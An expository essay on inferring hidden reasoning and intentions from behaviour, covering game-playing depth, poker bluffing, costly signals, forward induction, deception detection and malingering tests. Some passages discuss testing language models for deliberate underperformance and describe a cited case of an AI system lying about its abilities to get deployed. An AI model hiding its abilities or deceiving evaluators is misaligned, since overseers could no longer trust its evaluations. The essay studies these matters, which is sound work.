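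4. It stops searching at some point and plays the move that looks best.

They then looked for the settings, including the weights, the rate of oversights and the amount of searching, that best predicted each person's moves. They defined planning depth as the length of the best line of play in the resulting search. An observer can infer this depth from moves because some moves look good at first but bad a few turns later, so a player who searches further will avoid them.

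In games between 40 people, the fitted model predicted 41% of the moves not used to fit it. Thirty observers who knew the game could barely tell the model's play from a human's. They were right 55% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

To study expertise, the researchers had 30 people play five sessions against computer opponents. Planning depth rose by about a quarter of a move per session and oversights became rarer, but the weights players gave to the patterns did not improve. Their ratings rose by about 90 Elo points, where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time. The researchers attributed 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to better attention. Among 1,000 users of a mobile version, depth and attention also improved with experience. Their weights improved too, perhaps because they had started with worse ones.

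Another experiment tested the measure by limiting players to 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. Depth increased with the time allowed, as expected if the measure reflects how much people are working out. The players did not play significantly better, apparently because they also overlooked more when they had the most time.

An observer can be more confident about which of two players plans further ahead than about exactly how many moves either plans. The model fits people best with a depth of 4 to 6 moves, and *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* gives a depth of about 5 for its version of the expert model. Players usually report planning fewer moves ahead. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute the difference to the model, which plans later moves only loosely and often keeps searching after its choice is settled.

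### What mistakes and thinking time add

A player may lose because they failed to look ahead or because they overlooked a threat on the board. The type of mistake helps an observer tell which happened. A player who misses a win on the very next move probably overlooked it, since even the shallowest search covers that move. If a player blocks every immediate threat but repeatedly falls into traps that take effect four moves later, they are more likely to be searching too little. Van Opheusden and colleagues compared their model with 22 alternatives and found that they needed both search and oversights to predict people's moves. An observer who doesn't account for oversights could mistake inattention for shallow planning.

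Response times provide a check that does not depend on the moves. The researchers fitted the model to each person's moves, then used its search to predict how long that person would take over each one. Predicted and actual times had an average correlation of 0.35. In a separate experiment with ten people, the squares included in the model's search had a correlation of 0.54 with where the players looked. These moderate correlations are evidence that people carry out a search somewhat like the model's, rather than merely choosing moves as if they had.

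A long pause does not by itself mean deep thought. Over the five sessions, players became faster even as their planning became deeper. The time a player takes also depends on how much the move would improve with more thought. In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) measured this in more than 12 million games. They used a chess program to find the best move after a shallow search and after a deep one, and calculated how much better the second move was. Players took longer over positions where the deeper search helped more, and the relationship was stronger among better players.

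A quick move is weak evidence of shallow thinking when the player's first idea is also the best one. It is stronger evidence when further search would have changed the choice, though the player may have been short of time.

### Applying the tests to language models

Ring games and guessing games require only choices, so an observer can also use them to test a language model. The model's training data may include descriptions of the two-thirds game and how people usually play it, so a guess of 22 may come from that data rather than from two steps of reasoning. A ring game with new payoff tables is harder to answer from training data alone.

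A single result shows how far ahead an agent reasoned in that game, which may be less far than it can. A model told it is playing against students may stop at level 2 because it expects the students to stop at level 1. The observer can test this by describing the opponents as perfectly rational, or by explaining the game as Alaoui and Penta did. Such tests are easier to run on a model than on people, because the observer can restart the model each time with no memory of earlier rounds.

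If the model plays at a higher level against stronger opponents, its first result was below its capacity. If only the explanation raises its level, it was probably limited by its understanding. If nothing raises its level, it may be unable to go further, or it may not be trying.

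## What can be learned from an agent that knows it is being watched?

An agent that knows somebody is watching may choose an action partly for what the observer will conclude from it. In poker, opponents can infer something about a player's hand from her bet only if they know how often she bets with each hand, and she can choose those frequencies with their reasoning in mind.

### Three-card poker

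In *A Simplified Two-Person Poker*, the mathematician Harold Kuhn reduced poker to a game small enough to solve exactly. Two players each put one chip in the pot and draw one card from a pack of three (the Jack, Queen and King in modern versions). The first player either bets one more chip or checks (declines to bet). If she bets, the second player can call by matching the bet, or fold and lose the chip he put in. If she checks, he can also check, or he can bet, and she must then call or fold. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

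The first player has infinitely many equilibrium policies. In each, she bets a Jack with some probability α of at most 1/3, bets a King with probability 3α, and always checks a Queen. Betting the Jack is a bluff. Kuhn calls checking the King "underbidding", and poker players call it slow-playing. Its purpose is to draw a bet from a weaker hand (*Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games*, 2026).

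She has to bet Kings three times as often as Jacks because of what her opponent would otherwise do. Suppose he holds the Queen and she bets. Folding costs him 1 chip. Calling wins him 2 chips if she has the Jack and loses him 2 if she has the King. If p is the probability that she has the King, calling is worth

2 × (1 − p) − 2 × p = 2 − 4p,

which equals −1 when p is 3/4. At that ratio he does equally well by calling and by folding. If she bluffed more often he would always call, and her bluffs would lose money. If she bluffed less often he would always fold, and she would gain by bluffing more.

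So whenever she bets, a spectator who cannot see any cards should think it 75% likely that she has the King, whichever of these policies she follows. A check is different:

P(King | check) = (1 − 3α) ÷ ((1 − α) + 1 + (1 − 3α)) = (1 − 3α) ÷ (3 − 4α)

| α | How often she bets a King | Jack, after a check | Queen, after a check | King, after a check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Never | 33% | 33% | 33% |
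| 1/6 | Half the time | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| 1/3 | Always | 40% | 60% | 0% |

When α is 0, she checks every card, so the spectator learns nothing from a check. This is called pooling. When α is 1/3, she always bets a King, so a check rules out the King. How much a weak-looking move reveals therefore depends on what she would have done with the other cards.

The spectator cannot work out α from the rules. If both players follow equilibrium policies, the first player loses an average of 1/18 of a chip per hand whatever α is, so she has no reason to prefer one value to another. Larrouy and Lecouteux (2017) argue more generally, in *Mindreading and Endogenous Beliefs in Games*, that game theory can list the equilibria of a game but often gives a player no reason to expect one rather than another. They suggest that people form this expectation by imagining themselves in the other player's place,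 which works only if the other player reasons as they do.

What a check reveals can depend on the size of the bet. Kuhn also solved the game for bets that differ from the opening stake. If the bet is smaller than the stake, the first player always bets a King, so a check rules one out. If the bet is larger, she checks every card, so a check reveals nothing. An observer who learned to read checks in one game could be badly wrong in another that differed only in its stakes.

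A spectator can also learn from watching many hands. If the first player follows one of Kuhn's equilibria, she bets in 4α ÷ 3 of all hands, so betting in one hand out of five means α is 0.15, and she has a King 23% of the time when she checks. But a player who never bluffs and bets 60% of her Kings also bets in one hand out of five. She has a King 17% of the time when she checks and every time she bets. The spectator can tell these two players apart only by seeing the cards behind some of their bets, and those cards stay hidden whenever the opponent folds.

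Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026), in *AlphaExploitem*, trained a poker program to use the record of earlier hands against the same opponent. Against weak opponents, it won about twice as much per hand as when the researchers hid that record. But most of these opponents followed fixed policies. A person who knew that somebody was keeping a record could play honestly for a while to earn trust, then start to bluff.

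### Costly signals

In 1973 the economist Michael Spence asked what an employer can learn from a diploma that every applicant would like to have. In his simplest example, able workers are worth 2 to the employer and other workers are worth 1. The employer cannot tell them apart, but can see how much education they have. Education makes nobody more productive, but able workers find it easier, so y units cost them y ÷ 2 and cost the others y. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least a certain amount of education, and 1 to everyone else.

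Meeting the standard raises a worker's pay by 1. If the standard is 1.5 units, able workers pay 0.75 to gain 1, so they study. The others would have to pay 1.5 to gain 1, so they don't. The employer can then tell the types apart, which economists call *separation*. It requires that

cost to the able < gain from being thought able < cost to the others.

With Spence's numbers, any standard between 1 and 2 satisfies this condition. If the standard is 0.8, everybody studies, so an observer learns nothing from the diploma. If it is 2.5, nobody studies. If education cost both types the same, no standard could separate them, however expensive it was. An observer should therefore ask how much more a signal would have cost somebody who was faking it, since the total cost may not be very informative.

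Even a signal that separates the types in this example shows only that its sender found it worth sending. If rich parents make education cheap for some of the less able workers, those workers will study too, and the employer will mistake them for able ones. Kuhn's game also does not fully meet Spence's condition. A bet is riskier with a Jack than with a King, but not by enough to deter every bluff, so a bet is good evidence of a King but not proof.

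### Signals, indices and promises

Three years before Spence, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished *signals* from *indices* in *The Logic of Images in International Relations*. Jervis used "signal" more narrowly than economists do, to mean something whose meaning is set by agreement or custom, like a diplomatic note. A lying government can send one as easily as a sincere government can. An index is behaviour that the observer believes is tied to the agent's real abilities or intentions. A promise not to invade is a signal. Moving fuel, ammunition and field hospitals to the border is closer to an index, because an army needs them to invade and would rather not pay to move them otherwise.

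An index is useful only while the agent cannot easily fake it or has no reason to. Once an agent knows what the observer looks for, it can produce the same evidence on purpose or obscure it, as Egypt did by holding repeated military exercises before its attack in 1973. Observers therefore have a reason to keep quiet about the indices they rely on, because an agent that doesn't know which of its habits are informative has no particular reason to disguise them.

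In 1997 James Fearon, another political scientist, divided costly signals into two kinds. A government *sinks costs* when it spends money it cannot get back, for instance by mobilising troops. It *ties its hands* when it ensures that it will suffer later if it breaks its word, for instance by making a public threat that its leader would lose votes for abandoning.

An expensive signal can reveal how much an agent wants something. Suppose a rival doesn't know whether a government values a disputed island at 10 or 3, and the government could win it in a war that costs 6. With no signal, a keen government, which values the island at 10, would fight for a net gain of 4. One that values it at 3 would give way, because fighting would leave it 3 worse off. Now suppose mobilising costs 5 and would persuade the rival to hand over the island. The keen government would come out 5 ahead and the other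 2 behind, so only the keen one would mobilise. The rival can therefore infer from mobilisation that the government values the island at 10.

Suppose the leader instead makes a public threat and would lose 5 by backing down. If the rival gives in, the leader loses nothing, so both types of government would like to make the threat. If the rival refuses, even the less keen government will fight, since it loses 3 by fighting and 5 by backing down. The rival can therefore believe the threat without learning what the island is worth to the government. A war that follows is also poor evidence of that worth, because the threat may have created the reason to fight.

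In Fearon's own model, the government can have many possible levels of interest, and the rival decides whether to resist. Leaders do better on average by tying their hands, although this carries a greater risk of war. In equilibrium, they never bluff by sending either kind of signal and then backing down.

### Giving up a sure thing

An agent can also reveal its plans by what it turns down. Suppose Ann and Ben must each choose the theatre or the cinema without talking to each other. If both choose the theatre, Ann gets 3 and Ben gets 1. If both choose the cinema, Ann gets 1 and Ben gets 3. If they choose differently, neither gets anything. Before they choose, Ann can take a sure 2 instead of playing, and Ben sees her turn it down.

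Ben can reason as follows:

1. The cinema can pay Ann at most 1, which is less than the 2 she has just refused.
2. If she is rational, she must therefore be planning to go to the theatre.
3. She must also think it likely that he will go there, since otherwise she would have taken the 2.
4. His best reply is to go to the theatre and get 1 instead of nothing.

If Ann expects him to reason like this, she should turn down the 2. Game theorists call this reasoning *forward induction*. Her refusal resembles Spence's diploma because it makes sense only for someone who expects to get 3, but it reveals a plan and a belief instead of a fixed ability. If the sure payment were 0.5, Ann would refuse it whichever outcome she expected, and Ben would learn nothing about where she was going.

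The argument depends on what else Ben thinks could explain her refusal. Schipper and Zhou (2023), in *Level-k Thinking in the Extensive Form*, show how this matters in a game with the same structure. Suppose Ben assumes that Ann either expects him to choose at random or is choosing at random herself. If she expected him to choose at random, going to the theatre would be worth 1.5 to her on average, so she would take the 2. When she refuses it, Ben concludes that she is choosing at random. This follows from his assumption, but he has considered too few explanations. His best reply to a random choice is the cinema, so he goes there and Ann gets nothing.

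Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1993), in *Forward Induction in the Battle-of-the-Sexes Games*, tested whether people reason this way. Their subjects played 22 rounds of a similar game against changing, anonymous partners. In the last 11 rounds, according to Schipper and Zhou, 20% of first players took the sure payment, 78% refused it and then played for their own favourite outcome, and 92% of second players gave way to them.

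Cooper and colleagues found only limited support for forward induction, even though these figures look like strong support. Offering a sure payment to just one player also makes that player stand out, which may lead both players to settle on that player's favourite outcome. To separate the two explanations, Cooper and colleagues ran another version in which the sure payment was worth less than either way of coordinating. Refusing it then reveals nothing about which outcome the first player is aiming for, so forward induction can't explain any remaining tendency for the second player to give way. They concluded that the option had worked partly by singling out the first player.

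The results are weaker still when the game offers a fair compromise. In *An Experiment on Forward versus Backward Induction* (Balkenborg and Nagel, 2015), the first player could take a sure 7 or enter a game in which one way of coordinating paid 6 to each player and another paid the first player more than 7. Forward induction implies that a first player who enters is aiming for the larger amount. According to Schipper and Zhou's reanalysis, 88% of first players took the 7 and only 2% entered and played for more. The other 10% entered and chose an action that could never pay them as much as 7.

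An observer who inferred from a player's entry that she wanted more than 7 would therefore have been wrong about four times in five. Some of these players may have been careless. Others may have preferred an even split to a slightly larger payment for themselves, in which case they acted sensibly on a preference the observer had left out. Of the second players whose partners entered, 57% gave way. Balkenborg and Nagel found that a rival theory, in which players expect the even split and so stay out, fitted their data much better.

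Schipper and Zhou also looked at an experiment with 230 people by Piotr Evdokimov and Aldo Rustichini. The sure payment was again 7, the first player's favourite outcome paid her 10, and failing to coordinate paid nothing. This time 78% of second players gave way, so entering and playing for 10 would have earned 7.8 on average. Even so, 62% of first players took the 7. They may not have trusted their partners to draw the right conclusion, or they may have thought an extra 0.8 was not worth a 22% risk of getting nothing. So a person's decision to stay out shows much less about what she expected than a decision to enter does.

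Evidence from other games is also mixed. *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?* (2016) found no conclusive evidence that players use forward induction. An observer can reasonably treat a refused payment as a clue to an agent's plans, but should allow for mistakes, preferences about fairness, and agents who never expected anyone to interpret the refusal.

### An agent that misunderstands the test

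So far the agent has known what the observer is looking for. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025), in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs*, describe an AI system that is mistaken about this. A human can already see the system's abilities, wants to know whether it is honest about them, and will deploy it only if it is. The system wants to be deployed, but it thinks the human cannot see its abilities and will reject it if they are high. If they are high, it pretends they are low, and the human catches it lying and rejects it.

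If both sides understood that this was a test of honesty, the system would tell the truth and the human would deploy it. If both thought it was a test of ability, the system would report low ability and the human would deploy it. The actual outcome is not an equilibrium of either game. The system wanted to be deployed and chose sensibly given its beliefs, but an observer who assumed that it understood the test might conclude that it didn't want to be deployed, or that it was irrational. To interpret how an agent behaves when it knows it is being watched, the observer needs to know what the agent thinks the observer wants, as well as what it thinks about the rest of the world.

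### Noticing deception without understanding it

Using Bayes' rule can leave an observer worse off when the agent understands the observer better than the observer understands the agent. Alon, Barnby and colleagues (2024) simulated this with a bargaining game in *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection*. In each of 12 rounds, a sender has 1 unit of money and offers the receiver a share of it, in steps of a tenth. If the receiver accepts, they split the money as proposed, and if she refuses, neither gets anything.

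The receiver believes the sender is one of three types. One makes offers at random. The other two want to keep as much as possible and differ in the smallest share they will settle for. They start with offers near zero and raise them when the receiver refuses. She should therefore turn down low offers from these two types until the offers improve, but accept every offer from a random sender, because refusing doesn't affect his next offer.

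The deceiver is a greedy sender who can work out how she will reason. He opens with a fairly generous offer. Suppose a random sender would make that offer 9% of the time and each of the greedy types she knows about would make it 0.4% of the time. If she began by thinking all three equally likely, her belief that he is random jumps from 33% to

0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.004 + 0.004) ≈ 92%.

He then cuts his offers sharply, and she keeps accepting. A random sender is equally likely to produce any run of offers, so a run of low offers doesn't rule one out. In the simulations, she continued to believe throughout the game that the sender was random, and he kept between 40% and 70% more than she expected.

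She did the arithmetic correctly, but Bayes' rule divides probability only among the explanations on the observer's list, so one can end up with nearly all of it because the others fit even worse. To notice that none of them fits well, the observer has to test each one separately. Alon and colleagues gave the receiver two such tests.

The first compares the sender's behaviour with what each type would typically do. Random offers should vary, for example, so a long run of offers of 0.1 is suspicious even though it is no less likely than any other particular sequence. The receiver can measure this with a file-compression program, which shortens repetitive sequences more than varied ones. The receiver simulates many sequences from each type and checks whether the sender's actual sequence compresses about as well as they do.

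The other test compares what the receiver has earned with what she should have earned against that type. Random offers average half a unit, so she should collect about 6 units over 12 rounds if she accepts every offer. She would collect 3 or less from a random sender in well under 1% of games, so a total of 3 gives her good reason to doubt that her sender is random, whatever Bayes' rule implies about the other two types.

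If a type fails either test, she rules it out for the rest of the game. If she has ruled out all three, she concludes she is facing somebody she has no model of, and refuses every further offer. Refusing costs them both money. In the simulations, the sender knew about the tests and could predict when he would fail them, so the threat of refusal affected his offers from the start. He still posed as a random sender, but he had to vary his offers and make enough generous ones to keep her earnings believable. In one version, the ratio of his earnings to hers fell by more than 40%.

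The tests also produced false alarms. When Alon and colleagues made the tests strict, the receiver often mistook a truly random sender for a deceiver and lost money by refusing his offers. Lenient tests gave the deceiver more room to cheat. No setting worked best against every sender, and the receiver couldn't match the setting to the sender because she didn't know which kind she faced. Against a deceiver, strict tests sometimes left her worse off than having no tests.

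A failed test also doesn't show that the agent meant to deceive. An honest agent may have made a mistake, or may be of a type the observer hadn't considered. Even an unexpectedly generous sender would fail Alon and colleagues' test of earnings. They suggest that an oversensitive version of this mechanism might help explain paranoid thinking in people, who could come to see deception everywhere without reasoning excessively about others' minds. Both players in their study were computer programs, so they did not test this idea on people.

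The receiver learns that her explanations have failed, but not what the deceiver wants or how the trick works. She might do better to put that effort into reasoning one step deeper, so that she could recognise this kind of sender. Alon and colleagues warn that this could become an arms race, since a deceiver who knows how she learns can manipulate her learning as well. The tests give her more limited protection. To keep passing them, the deceiver has to behave more and more like the sender he is pretending to be, and she keeps the money from each generous offer he makes to do so.

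## How is chosen withdrawal told apart from real loss of capacity?

An agent may be able to mislead an observer by doing nothing. Suppose detectives question a clerk about a theft from her office, and she says she remembers nothing about the evening it happened. She may have lost the memory or be hiding what she knows. Doctors face a similar problem when a patient does not move his leg, as did psychologists whose dogs stopped trying to escape electric shocks.

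An agent that gives up, or never starts, may be unable to act. It may be able to act but believe that acting is useless. Or it may be holding back on purpose, usually because it gains something by seeming unable. All three look alike while the agent does nothing, but each should lead to a different reaction when an observer changes the situation.

| Why the agent does nothing | Acting would gain it more | Somebody shows it that acting works | It thinks nobody is watching |
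|---|---|---|---|
| It cannot act | Still fails | Still fails | Still fails |
| It believes acting is useless | Probably still doesn't try | Starts trying, and continues without help | Still doesn't try |
| It is holding back on purpose | Acts if the gain outweighs what it gets by seeming unable | No change, because it already knew | Acts |

An agent that weighs costs against benefits will try if

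(chance of success, as it sees it) × (gain from success) > cost of trying.

Suppose an agent loses 1 point by trying and thinks it has a 1% chance of success. A gain of 10 points is too small to make it try, but a gain of 200 is enough. If it thinks it has no chance, no gain is large enough. Showing the agent that acting works is therefore a better test for lost hope than raising the stakes, because it changes the agent's estimate of its chance.

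Higher stakes are more useful for detecting pretence. Someone faking a leg injury to claim £50,000 may refuse £100 to stand up, but will probably run from a fire. Watching in secret should also work, but an agent with something to hide has reason to suspect a hidden camera. The forced-choice test avoids this problem because it can expose people who know they are taking it.

### Scoring worse than a coin

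In a forced-choice test, the examinee must pick one of two answers to every question, guessing when she doesn't know. *A Bayesian Latent Group Analysis for Detecting Poor Effort* describes how Pankratz, Fausti and Peed used the method in 1975 on a young patient with apparent hearing loss who had repeatedly sought compensation. In such a test, the examiner plays a sound on half of the trials and asks each time whether there was one. A deaf person can only guess and will be right about half the time, while someone who hears the sounds and denies it will be right less often.

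Examiners can test the clerk's memory in the same way. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* (2019) explains that they take details of the crime from police reports or witness statements and pair each with a plausible wrong answer. They might ask the clerk whether the thief carried the cash in a blue bag or a brown one. If she remembers nothing, she should get about 25 out of 50 such questions right. The probability that a guesser gets 15 or fewer right is

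(number of ways to get 0, 1, 2, … or 15 right) ÷ 2⁵⁰ ≈ 0.003,

or 0.3%. A score of 15 therefore suggests that the clerk recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. Failure is usually weak evidence about capacity, but here it is evidence that she has kept her memory, since she could not have avoided the right answers without knowing them. The same logic works for language models.

The 0.3% figure holds only if a guesser finds both answers equally attractive. If the wrong answers sound more likely, so that someone with no memory of the crime picks the right one only 40% of the time, the probability of scoring 15 or less rises to about 10%. Examiners can check for this bias by giving the questions to people who know nothing about the crime. A low score also doesn't show how the clerk learned the answers, since she may have read about the theft in a newspaper.

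A test of memory for a single event may also be too short. With ten questions, a guesser gets two or fewer right about 5% of the time, so even a very low score is weak evidence. Tests of hearing or sight don't have this problem because the examiner can repeat the trials as often as needed.

### What a normal score leaves open

A score near 50% does much less to clear the clerk than a very low score does to incriminate her. Suppose 20% of the people who take such a test are feigning. Suppose also that 30% of feigners score significantly below chance, compared with 1% of everyone else. Bayes' rule gives

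P(feigning | below chance) = (0.3 × 0.2) ÷ (0.3 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.8) = 0.06 ÷ 0.068 ≈ 0.88

P(feigning | not below chance) = (0.7 × 0.2) ÷ (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.99 × 0.8) = 0.14 ÷ 0.932 ≈ 0.15.

A score below chance raises the probability of feigning from 20% to 88%, but any other score lowers it only to 15%, because most feigners avoid scoring below chance.

The numbers in the example are invented. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that laboratory tests detect between 40% and 60% of feigners and correctly clear about 95% of genuine cases. If a test detects half of feigners and clears 95% of genuine cases, and 20% of examinees are feigning, a low score raises the probability of feigning from 20% to 71%, and any other score lowers it to 12%. This test detects more feigners than the one in the example, but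 it also wrongly flags more honest people, so a low score is weaker evidence of feigning.

Feigners can avoid detection by thinking about how the test works. According to Orthey and colleagues, about 40% of laboratory feigners just choose wrong answers. Another 45% to 50% expect the examiner to look for that, so they mix right and wrong answers to score near 50%, which makes their total scores indistinguishable from those of genuine cases.

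The order of a person's answers might reveal whether they are really guessing or only pretending to, because people are bad at imitating chance. When people try to produce a random sequence of two options, they switch from one to the other about 60% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin. The difference is hard to see in a short test. Over 100 questions, it is about ten extra switches, or two standard deviations, but over 24 questions it is only about one standard deviation.

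Orthey and colleagues tried this with 73 students who pretended to be red-green colour-blind and said afterwards that they had mixed their answers. In each of 100 trials, a student saw a red shape and a green one and had to pick the green one. The researchers compared the students' answers with 10,000 simulated sets of pure guesses. Accuracy was the probability that a randomly chosen feigner looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen guesser, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. In the standard version of the test, the total score had an accuracy of 0.53 and the number of switches 0.69.

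In another version, the researchers made the colours fainter on some trials. This should make no difference to someone who cannot tell red from green, but a feigner may suppose that even a colour-blind person would do better with strong colours. For 28% of the feigners, the answers varied with colour strength to a degree that only 5% of guessers reached by luck. Some did better when the colours were strong and others did worse. Accuracy was 0.70. Here the number of switches no longer identified feigners reliably, perhaps because the feigners were thinking about the colours instead.

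Both methods did better than the total score, but neither is accurate enough to settle an individual case. The comparison with simulated guessers may also overstate the methods' accuracy. Pure red and pure green can differ in brightness on a screen, so real colour-blind people might not answer at random.

To fake an impairment convincingly, a person has to know how a real one affects performance, which is often hard to guess. Orthey and colleagues describe a patient who had to remember a five-digit number and then pick it out of a pair. He did this 24 times each after delays of five, ten and fifteen seconds. The task was so easy that a five-year-old scored above chance at every delay. The patient scored at chance after five seconds and below chance after the longer delays, apparently because he thought a longer wait should make the task harder.

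Some tests rely entirely on mistakes that patients with real memory problems rarely make. In the Test of Memory Malingering, examinees look at 50 drawings of common objects and then pick each one out of a pair. *Testing Claims of Crime-Related Amnesia* (2018) explains that patients with real brain disorders do well, so a score below 45 suggests feigning. But a score of 40 is far above the 25 expected from guessing, so it doesn't show that the examinee avoided answers they knew. They could also have scored that low because they were exhausted or didn't care about the test.

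### Dogs that stopped trying to escape

Forced-choice tests are used to detect people who are holding back on purpose. An agent can also withdraw because it believes acting is useless, without hiding anything. Psychologists know this kind of withdrawal best from experiments on dogs in the 1960s.

In *Failure to Escape Traumatic Shock*, Seligman and Maier (1967) strapped two groups of eight dogs into a harness and gave each dog 64 electric shocks. Dogs in one group could stop each shock by pressing a panel with their heads. The other group received shocks of the same average length, but their panels did nothing. A third group of eight received no shocks in the harness. A day later, the researchers put each dog in a box with two compartments, where it could escape a shock by jumping over a shoulder-high barrier.

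Six of the eight dogs that had been unable to stop the earlier shocks failed to escape on at least nine of ten trials. Only one of the unshocked dogs did as badly, and none of the dogs that had been able to stop the shocks did. When the researchers tested the six dogs again a week later, five failed every time. Some of the passive dogs occasionally jumped the barrier and ended the shock, but then stayed put on the next trial. A single success showed that a dog could jump, but not that it had learned jumping would help.

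Seligman and Maier concluded that the dogs stopped trying because they had learned that nothing they did affected the shocks. They called this *learned helplessness*. The first two groups of dogs had received similar shocks, so pain or injury alone could not explain the difference between the groups.

Seligman, Maier and Geer (1968), in *Alleviation of Learned Helplessness in the Dog*, summarise earlier experiments that ruled out some other explanations for the dogs' failure to escape. Stronger shocks did not make the dogs escape, even at an intensity just below the level at which some dogs' muscles lock, so they had not just got used to the shocks and stopped minding them. Dogs that had been paralysed with a drug during the first shocks also failed to escape later. They could not have practised any movement while paralysed, so the failure was not due to a movement learned in the harness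 that got in the way of jumping.

Seligman and colleagues then tried to cure four dogs that had failed on almost every trial. They first removed the barrier, leaving only a low divider, and called to each dog from the safe side. One dog began to cross reliably after 20 trials. The other three did not move, so the researchers tied leashes to them and pulled them across. These dogs needed 20, 35 and 50 pulls before they crossed unaided, and the researchers needed gradually less force to move them. When they raised the barrier back to shoulder height, all four dogs escaped or avoided the shock on every trial.

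This is the recovery the table predicts for an agent that believes acting is useless. Pulling a dog across a box would not repair damaged legs, and it is hard to see what a dog would gain by pretending. The study had only four dogs and no untreated group for comparison, but the dogs had been failing for at least a week and recovered during the treatment. An observer who had stopped after ten pulls might have concluded that the dogs were unable to cross.

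### What the theory got backwards

If two days passed between the harness and the box, instead of one, the dogs escaped normally. This result had never fitted the theory well, because a dog that had learned that its actions were useless should not have forgotten it so quickly. In 1976 Maier and Seligman discussed a rival explanation, in which severe stress uses up a chemical that the brain needs for movement. On that account, the dogs that failed to escape were closer to being unable to act.

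In *Learned helplessness at fifty*, Maier and Seligman (2016) wrote that their original theory of what the animals learn "got it backward". Passivity is the brain's unlearned response to prolonged shocks or similar events, and an animal can instead learn that it has control.

The 1967 experiment could not distinguish these theories. Dogs without control over the shocks did badly, while dogs with control did about as well as dogs that had received no shocks. This would happen if the lack of control caused the harm, or if the shocks caused it and control prevented it. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023), in *From helplessness to controllability*, say that they had not considered the second possibility at the time.

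Experiments on the brains of rats changed their minds. Prolonged shocks strongly activate cells in the brainstem that release serotonin, which suppresses escape and increases fear. When a male rat can stop the shocks by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this and quietens those cells. When researchers switched off that part of the cortex during the shocks, rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as others but later behaved as if they had never had control. When researchers activated the same region in rats that had no control, those rats later escaped well. The changes in the brainstem last only a few days, which explains why the passivity does too.

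Learning the right action does not always protect an animal from later passivity. Baratta and colleagues report that female rats turned the wheel as well as males did but were just as passive afterwards as rats without control. The females seemed to have learned the action as a habit, using a different brain circuit from the males. When the researchers shifted them to the males' circuit, having control protected them too. An observer could not have predicted from the wheel-turning alone which rats would later become passive.

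This kind of passive animal does not fit neatly into the table. Its muscles work, and it need not have learned that acting is useless, but the state of its brain makes it less likely to try. Under the revised theory, the dogs learned from being pulled on leashes that they could control the shocks, while under the original theory the pulling corrected their false belief that nothing would help. Both theories predict the same recovery. Helping the dogs showed that they were physically able to escape, but researchers had to intervene in animals' brains to find out why such animals hadn't tried.

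### Strength that returns when attention moves

Proof that the body works doesn't show that someone is holding back on purpose. People with functional neurological disorder have symptoms such as weakness or seizures that they experience as involuntary, although the affected parts of the body can still work normally. Berlot, Pollak and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical and demographic associations of recorded feigning in functional neurological disorder*, explain that doctors diagnose the disorder largely by showing that this ability remains. Patients have trouble accessing or controlling the ability.

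For a weak leg, doctors commonly use a test that the American physician Charles Hoover described in 1908:

1. The patient presses down with the heel of the weak leg as hard as he can, and the doctor feels how weak the push is.
2. He then lifts the other leg while the doctor pushes against it.
3. The doctor checks whether the heel of the weak leg now presses down harder.

Lifting one leg normally makes the other push down automatically. Damage to the nerves or muscles weakens both this automatic push and a deliberate one. If the automatic push is strong but the deliberate one is weak, the patient has *Hoover's sign*. *Hacking the Predictive Mind* explains that lifting the good leg draws the patient's attention away from the weak one, which then works.

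In *Quantitative Measurement of Hoover's Sign*, Kanbayashi, Nigam and colleagues (2026) built a sensor that measures both pushes. They tested it on 42 healthy volunteers, who first used their legs normally and then pretended one was weak. The table gives the strength of the automatic push divided by that of the deliberate push.

| Condition | Average ratio |
|---|---|
| Healthy, right leg | 0.60 |
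| Healthy, left leg | 0.62 |
| Pretending to be slightly weak | 1.26 |
| Pretending to be too weak to walk | 1.83 |

With a cut-off of 0.95, the sensor correctly identified 91% of the measurements from legs that volunteers pretended were too weak to walk on, and 94% of those from healthy legs. The researchers used pretence as a stand-in for functional weakness because both produce a similar pattern. They state that functional weakness is not feigned, and they do not want the sensor used to catch people who are faking.

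That similarity is why Hoover's sign cannot prove deceit. Suppose 90% of patients with functional weakness show it, and so do 90% of people who pretend. If a doctor put the chance of pretence at 5% and of functional weakness at 95% before the test, seeing the sign gives her no reason to change those estimates. It only makes damage to the nerves or muscles a less likely explanation.

It is uncertain how strongly the sign supports even that conclusion. *A practical guide to assessing functional motor weakness* (2025) reports pooled figures in which the sign detects 94% of functional cases and correctly rules out functional weakness in 99% of other cases. But the only study that followed patients forward from the test had eight participants, and the sign detected 63% of the functional cases. Kanbayashi and colleagues add that doctors often use the sign to make the diagnosis. Studies that then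 judge the sign by its agreement with the diagnosis are therefore partly circular.

Other evidence suggests that most of these patients are not pretending. *Understanding Functional Neurological Disorder* (2024) notes that doctors have recorded similar symptoms across centuries and cultures. It also describes an imaging study in which patients with a weak hand showed different brain activity from people told to feign one. A difference between groups does not show whether a particular patient is sincere. *A unifying theory for cognitive abnormalities in functional neurological disorders* (2018) reports that patients rarely score below chance on forced-choice tests. This is some evidence that they are sincere, but many feigners don't score below chance either, and people who are pretending may be less likely to volunteer for research.

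Medical records give a rough idea of how often doctors suspect pretence. Among 143,471 people diagnosed with functional neurological disorder, Berlot and colleagues found that 2.2% also had a record of feigning. After diagnosis, 1.36% received a label of *malingering*, which means feigning for some outside gain such as money. The figure was 0.17% for people with multiple sclerosis and 0.42% for people with depression.

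These records contain doctors' judgements, which may be wrong in either direction. Among patients with the disorder, the label was more common for men, Black patients, and people with a history of stigmatised illnesses such as HIV. Berlot and colleagues consider this possible evidence of bias. Doctors could also miss successful feigners, and most doctors meet very few people they can confidently say are pretending.

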